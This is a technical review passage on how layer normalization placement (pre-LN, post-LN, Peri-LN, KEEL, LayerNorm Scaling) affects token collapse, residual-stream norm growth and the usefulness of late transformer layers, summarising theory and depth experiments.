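Write each token's vector as $x_j = r_j\theta_j$, where $r_j$ is its length and $\theta_j$ its direction, and let LN scale vectors to length 1. Attention computes

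$$A_j = \sum_k w_{jk}\,\theta_k, \qquad w_{jk} = \frac{e^{\beta\,\theta_j\cdot\theta_k}}{\sum_l e^{\beta\,\theta_j\cdot\theta_l}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ concentrates attention on tokens that point in similar directions. In the pre-LN version, the stream changes at the rate $\dot x_j = A_j$. The part of $A_j$ along the token's own direction changes its length. The remaining part, $P_jA_j = A_j - (\theta_j\cdot A_j)\,\theta_j$, turns it:

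$$\dot r_j = \theta_j\cdot A_j, \qquad \dot\theta_j = \frac{1}{r_j}\,P_jA_j .$$

In the post-LN version, LN undoes every change in length, so $r_j$ stays at 1 and $\dot\theta_j = P_jA_j$. For tokens in the same positions, attention exerts the same force under both placements, but in pre-LN it turns a token of length 50 at a fiftieth of the speed.

The model also covers Peri-LN, which normalizes both what a sublayer reads and what it writes:

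$$x' = x + \text{LN}(F(\text{LN}(x))).$$

This divides the turning speed by $r_j\|A_j\|$. In the first layers, tokens point in nearly unrelated directions and their average $A_j$ is short, so Peri-LN turns them much further than the other two layouts. Once the tokens are similar, the length of $A_j$ is close to 1, and Peri-LN behaves like pre-LN.

### How fast tokens become alike

Suppose the tokens start at right angles to one another, each with length 1. By symmetry, all pairs keep a common cosine similarity $\gamma$, which begins to rise at the same rate in pre-LN and post-LN. The layouts separate later. When the tokens are nearly alike, the gap $\varepsilon = 1-\gamma$ follows

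$$\text{post-LN: } \dot\varepsilon \approx -2\varepsilon, \quad \varepsilon \approx Ce^{-2t}; \qquad \text{pre-LN: } \dot\varepsilon \approx -\frac{2\varepsilon}{r}, \quad r \approx t, \quad \varepsilon \approx \frac{C}{t^2}.$$

The gap shrinks by a factor of 100 every 2.3 units of time in post-LN, whereas the same reduction in pre-LN requires ten times the depth, for instance going from $t=10$ to $t=100$. The paper's table lists the speed at which the similarity changes, which falls as $1/t^3$ in pre-LN.

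Karagodin and colleagues derive the same late rates without the symmetric start, for tokens that already lie in a narrow cone. The query and key matrices can be any below a certain size, but the value matrix must still be the identity. They also prove that in post-LN, randomly placed tokens end up pointing in a single direction with probability one. For pre-LN, they prove this without further conditions only if there are fewer than $e^\beta$ tokens.

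The polynomial rate depends on the stream growing linearly, which happens because identity value matrices make every late update point along the stream. With random weights, the stream's norm grows only as $\sqrt t$. Substituting $r = \sqrt t$ into the same equation gives $\varepsilon \approx Ce^{-4\sqrt t}$, which decays more slowly than in post-LN but eventually faster than any power of $t$. In a trained model, later updates can grow in proportion to the stream, as they roughly do over much of GPT-2 XL. The force then grows as fast as the divisor $r$, and the slowdown disappears.

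The paper's experiments are simulations with 128 tokens and random weights, averaged over 100,000 runs per setting. They vary the dimension, the attention temperature and whether each layer gets new weights, and one setting matches the size of GPT-2 Small. In the main simulation, which uses 512 dimensions, tokens again become similar faster in late layers with post-LN than with pre-LN. The simulations don't include a trained model or feed-forward sublayers.

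Karagodin and colleagues conclude that pre-LN makes better use of depth, because tokens stay distinct for longer. Most researchers who study trained networks judge the same factor $1/r$ the opposite way, since a late layer that barely turns the stream looks wasted. The judgments differ because in the mathematical model, attention with identity matrices can only merge tokens, so it is good for late layers to do little. A trained layer might use the same turn to improve the prediction.

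### Collapse without a residual connection

Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, prove a collapse theorem that appears to conflict with this contrast, since it gives an exponential rate for both placements. Their layers consist of attention and LN:

$$\text{post-LN: } X' = \text{LN}(AXW), \qquad \text{pre-LN: } X' = A\,\text{LN}(X)\,W .$$

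Each row of $X$ is a token, $A$ contains the attention weights and $W$ is the value matrix. The theorem requires that every token can reach every other through attention, directly or over several layers. It also requires bounded query and key matrices, value matrices that rotate vectors without stretching them, and linearly independent initial token vectors. Under these conditions, all tokens converge exponentially to one direction. With a causal mask, as in GPT-2, not every token can reach every other, but the result still holds if no two tokens start more than 90 degrees apart.

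Placement makes no difference because the equations contain no residual connection. Both versions alternate attention with LN and differ only in which comes first. Layer outputs don't accumulate, so a pre-LN token vector never grows long enough to slow its rotation. The theorem is therefore compatible with the rates of Karagodin and colleagues, whose pre-LN slowdown comes entirely from the residual stream.

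Other value matrices can prevent the collapse. In a two-dimensional counterexample from the same paper, the first token attends only to itself, and the second gives equal weight to itself and the first. The value matrix turns $(a,b)$ into $(a,\,2a+b)$. If the first token has settled at $(0,1)$, the second can stay at $(-0.5,-0.87)$, 150 degrees away. Averaging the two gives $(-0.25, 0.07)$, the value matrix turns this into $(-0.25,-0.43)$, and LN returns the second token exactly to its original position. The paper also includes a proof that, more generally, attention with LN can have resting states of any rank from one to full.

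Wu and colleagues also measured four pretrained models, including post-LN BERT and pre-LN GPT-2, on 3,000 excerpts from Wikipedia. In all four, the tokens gradually concentrate in a narrow range of directions but remain linearly independent. Complete collapse therefore occurs in the simplified models but not in these trained ones, whether they use post-LN or pre-LN.

### The variance argument and its remedies

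The case against pre-LN in trained networks usually starts from the "curse of depth", a term from a 2025 paper on ineffective deep layers. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) restates the argument, which concerns how a sublayer's output responds to a small change in its input. For pre-LN, this derivative has the form

$$\frac{\partial x'}{\partial x} = I + \frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\,M ,$$

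where $M$ depends on the sublayer's weights and on the direction of $x$. If $\sigma$ grows exponentially with depth while $M$ stays the same size, the second term vanishes and deep layers come close to copying their input.

The two assumptions are hard to satisfy together, because exponential growth requires updates that grow in proportion to the residual stream. If these longer updates come from larger weights, as in GPT-2 XL, $M$ grows too, and the layers need not approach the identity. The argument works best when growth is moderate and the weights stay small.

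The 2026 paper also trained pre-LN models of equal width and different depth. As depth increased, the variance of the last layer's output rose and the paper's measures of layer use got worse. The deeper models also had more parameters, so depth was not the only difference between the models.

Mix-LN, one of two remedies that alter the normalization, uses post-LN in the lower layers and pre-LN in the upper ones. In the model of Karagodin and colleagues, this only delays the growth of the residual stream. If a 48-layer network switches after layer 12, the stream's length in the last layers is about 36 instead of 48, and tokens there still cluster at a polynomial rate.

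The curse-of-depth paper proposes the other remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, which keeps pre-LN and multiplies the LN output in layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt l$. This shortens both the stream and the late updates. Suppose every layer adds one uncorrelated update to an embedding of length 1, and the updates have length 1 without scaling and $1/\sqrt l$ with it. The table compares the two cases at layer 40.

| | Norm of stream entering layer 40 | Norm of update | Relative update size |
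|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 6.3 | 1 | 16% |
| Pre-LN with LayerNorm Scaling | 2.3 | 0.16 | 7% |

In this idealized network, LayerNorm Scaling makes the late layer's relative update less than half as large. Training can undo the $1/\sqrt l$ factor, because the learned gain multiplies the same vector and can grow by a factor of $\sqrt l$. LayerNorm Scaling therefore changes where training starts and how it proceeds, but not which functions the network can compute.

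*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) tested LayerNorm Scaling with three diagnostics of how much a model uses its later layers. It found no discernible benefit over the ordinary network and reports that LayerNorm Scaling concentrated computation in earlier layers, which is consistent with the calculation above. These results contradict the claim that the method strengthens deep layers. Differences in training could explain part of the conflict, since the best learning rate for LayerNorm Scaling can be several times that of ordinary pre-LN.

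In the same study, models that started training with few layers and gained more along the way did have higher depth scores than models trained at full depth from the start, with one exception on one dataset. Adding layers during training also gave this advantage in models with LayerNorm Scaling, at 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. How much a network uses its late layers therefore depends on its training history as well as its normalization.

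Results from very deep networks are a further reason to doubt that shrinking the stream is the right aim. Srivastava and Kanan trained models with up to 512 layers, using the best learning rate for each method. Peri-LN and LayerNorm Scaling, which both limit the stream's growth, got worse beyond 96 layers. Ordinary pre-LN kept improving up to 256 layers and got worse at 512. Srivastava and Kanan's own method, LayerRoPE, lets the stream grow larger. It improved almost steadily up to 512 layers and had the lowest loss at every depth. A design they label "Post-Norm" diverged at 192 layers and above, but they also give OLMo 2 this label, so its failure may not be evidence about post-LN. The experiment measured only loss, so it does not show whether individual late layers contributed more.

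### A return to post-LN

*Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives that gradients in plain post-LN transformers grow or shrink exponentially with the number of layers. Chen and Wei trace the shrinking to the residual connection. When an update is as long as the normalized vector it is added to, the sum is $\sqrt2$ times as long. LN then divides the sum by $\sqrt2$ to restore the length, which also divides the gradient by $\sqrt2$. After 64 sublayers, the gradient along the residual path is about $2^{-32}$ of its original size.

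Their design, KEEL, lengthens the residual before the addition and normalizes the sublayer's input once more:

$$x' = \text{LN}\big(\alpha x + F(\text{LN}(x))\big), \qquad \alpha = L ,$$

where $L$ is the number of sublayers in the whole network. The first layer omits the factor. Each LN now passes back a share $\alpha/\sqrt{\alpha^2+1}$ of the gradient, and over 64 sublayers 99% survives. Chen and Wei report that KEEL outperforms pre-LN at every depth they tested, from 64 to 1,024 sublayers, or 32 to 512 layers in the usual count. The largest gain, 16.5%, is in mathematics and programming. KEEL also trained smoothly at high learning rates that made pre-LN unstable.

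KEEL is a striking case for context mixing, because the factor $\alpha$ appears directly in the ratio. Suppose, as at the start of training, that an attention update has the same length as a normalized vector and comes entirely from other tokens. In a network of 64 sublayers, the context-mixing ratio is then

$$\frac{1}{1+64} = 1.5\%$$

in every KEEL attention block after the first layer. In a pre-LN network with equal and uncorrelated updates, the stream entering the last sublayer has length $\sqrt{64} = 8$, so an update there would have a ratio of $1/(1+8) = 11\%$, and earlier ratios are higher still. A post-LN network can therefore begin with a lower ratio than a pre-LN network at every comparable depth. Training may change both figures considerably, since the weights and gains can lengthen the updates.

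### Ten designs under one recipe

In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained ten designs with about 400 million parameters each on 8 billion tokens of educational web text. The designs share a backbone, data and optimizer, and each uses the learning rate that suited it best. They made deeper networks narrower to keep the number of parameters nearly constant, with shapes ranging from 16 layers with 1,216 coordinates to 70 layers with 640.

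The ten include ordinary pre-LN, Peri-LN, LayerNorm Scaling and two modified post-LN designs, KEEL and DeepNorm. Others redesign the residual connection. Hyper-connections (HC) keep four parallel residual streams and learn how to mix them. Attention residuals (AttnRes) give each sublayer a weighted average of the embedding and all earlier sublayer outputs, with weights that depend on the input.

Two tests measure how much the layers depend on one another. The first skips a layer and records how much a later layer's update changes, as a fraction of that update's normal size. The second swaps two layers and records the relative change in the model's loss. Wang and colleagues exclude pairs that involve the first quarter of the network, where almost every design has important layers. They then count the remaining pairs with a change above 0.45 in the first test and 0.15 in the second.

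| Design | Loss, 16 layers | Loss, 32 layers | Pairs with a strong skipping effect, 32 layers | Pairs with a strong swapping effect, 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 2.759 | 2.782 | 1% | 8% |
| HC | 2.729 | 2.699 | 7% | 35% |
| Full AttnRes | 2.751 | 2.718 | 16% | 46% |

Pre-LN models get slightly worse when they are made deeper and narrower, while HC and full AttnRes models improve. Full AttnRes also improves at 1.6 billion parameters, but HC shows no clear gain there. The other normalization designs, including KEEL and DeepNorm, have weak or irregular trends in loss and few strong interactions between late layers. The researchers had expected, however, that leaving out the first quarter might favor designs based on post-LN, such as KEEL and DeepNorm.

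This is the best-controlled evidence on layer use, and it does not support the idea that moving LN back onto the residual path makes late layers more useful. It is a limited test of placement, however, because none of the ten designs is plain post-LN, and both KEEL and DeepNorm multiply the residual by a factor above one. The 32-layer KEEL model also has only 64 sublayers, the lower end of the range where Chen and Wei report gains.

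The similarity of neighboring layers also depends on the learning rate, so Wang and colleagues gave all designs the same rate when they compared the angles between layers. Vectors in the pre-LN, Peri-LN, LayerNorm Scaling and KEEL models became broadly similar across depth. Vectors in the HC and AttnRes models changed more, and less evenly.

A layer can also interact strongly with others without being essential. Removing a single later layer from the HC model usually reduced accuracy only slightly on a test of school science questions, much as in the pre-LN model. HC's lower loss therefore does not come from making every layer essential.

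### Fixing the relative size of updates

In *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, Figliolia and Millidge compared their norm-agnostic architecture, which scales each update to the stream's norm, with ordinary pre-LN. They used mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Each model has about 900 million parameters, 150 million of them active, and was trained on 50 billion tokens. Again, the deeper models are narrower. The table gives accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short text, which they consider the least noisy of their benchmarks.

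| Layers | Coordinates | Pre-LN | Norm-agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1,408 | 50.8% | 51.7% |
| 22 | 1,280 | 51.3% | 52.6% |
| 28 | 1,120 | 51.4% | 53.3% |
| 34 | 1,024 | 51.6% | 53.0% |
| 40 | 928 | 51.5% | 53.4% |

The advantage is larger in the deeper models, though it does not grow with every increase in depth, and results on the other six benchmarks are mixed. In the 18-layer models, the norm-agnostic stream was about 120 times shorter than the ordinary one. The total angle through which a token turned across the network grew almost in proportion to depth in the norm-agnostic models and more slowly in the ordinary ones. After training, the average update had nearly the same relative size in every layer.

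The experimenters tried several rules for the initial relative size of the updates and got the best results with $1/\sqrt l$, which is how relative updates shrink in an untrained pre-LN network. Small updates in later layers are apparently not harmful at the start, provided the network can enlarge them during training.

One of their explanations for weak late layers is that LN removes the stream's length from the sublayer's input. To test this, they grouped the vectors of the ordinary models by direction and compared norms within each group. In the 18-layer model, the 10th and 90th percentiles were on average 0.72 and 1.30 times the group's mean norm, so a fixed update would be 1.8 times as large relative to the shorter stream as to the longer one. This mismatch between tokens is smaller in the 40-layer model, where the percentiles are 0.80 and 1.21 and the factor is 1.5. Since the norm-agnostic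 design helps more in deeper models, the mismatch is unlikely to be the main reason for its success.

### Does norm growth weaken late layers?

Figliolia and Millidge treat norm growth as the cause, and add that weight decay works against the larger updates that later layers would need to keep their influence. Their results fit this account, but their design changes more than the relative size of the updates.

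*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) reverses the causal direction, treating norm growth as the expected result of later layers staying influential. To overwrite what is already in the residual stream, a layer must write a vector of similar length. The paper suggests that the learned LN gains supply most of the extra length, because regularization keeps the weights small.

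The argument can't fully hold for GPT-2 XL. If every layer added an update as long as the residual stream and at right angles to it, the stream's norm would grow by 41% per layer, but the measured growth is 4.5%. That rate is consistent with layers that adjust the stream without overwriting it.

Several results suggest that late layers can be weak without a growing norm. The norm does not accumulate in KEEL or DeepNorm, yet their late layers interact as weakly as those of pre-LN by the measures in DepthBench. In both designs, as in a long pre-LN stream, the residual outweighs the update. In a 32-layer network, KEEL multiplies the residual by 64 and DeepNorm multiplies it by about 2.8. A small update relative to the residual may therefore be the common cause, with norm growth as one of several ways to produce it.

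Relative size, too, is only part of the explanation. A different training schedule raised the use of late layers without a new normalization design. Full AttnRes makes earlier outputs directly available, but it also averages them instead of summing them, which keeps the input from growing with depth, so its success can't be attributed to either change alone. In LayerRoPE, a larger stream accompanies lower loss. The growing norm seems to weaken late layers when their updates don't grow as quickly, and whether they do depends on training.

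### Useful layers, similar tokens and mixed context

These studies measure whether a layer affects the prediction, how far it rotates a vector, or how similar the tokens have become. The context-mixing ratio can change independently of all three.

In the model with identity matrices, suppose all 128 tokens point in the same direction, and consider one discrete attention step. Each token gives 1/128 of its attention to itself and the rest to others, so the context part has length 0.99. In post-LN, the token's own part has length 1.01, and the ratio is 50%. In pre-LN with a stream of length 50, the ratio is 1.9%. The ratios differ by a factor of 26, even though the tokens are equally similar in both networks and attention doesn't change any token's direction in either, because every source points the same way.

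A layer's usefulness can also differ from its ratio. Skipping a whole layer removes its feed-forward sublayer, which may matter greatly to the prediction even though it brings in nothing from other tokens. The resulting change in loss or in later updates therefore cannot be converted into a share of context.

None of the comparisons above includes context-mixing ratios for both a pre-LN and a post-LN model trained the same way. The translation models that Liu and colleagues trained in 2020 come closest in design, but their study did not separately measure how much of an update comes from other tokens and how much comes from the token itself.
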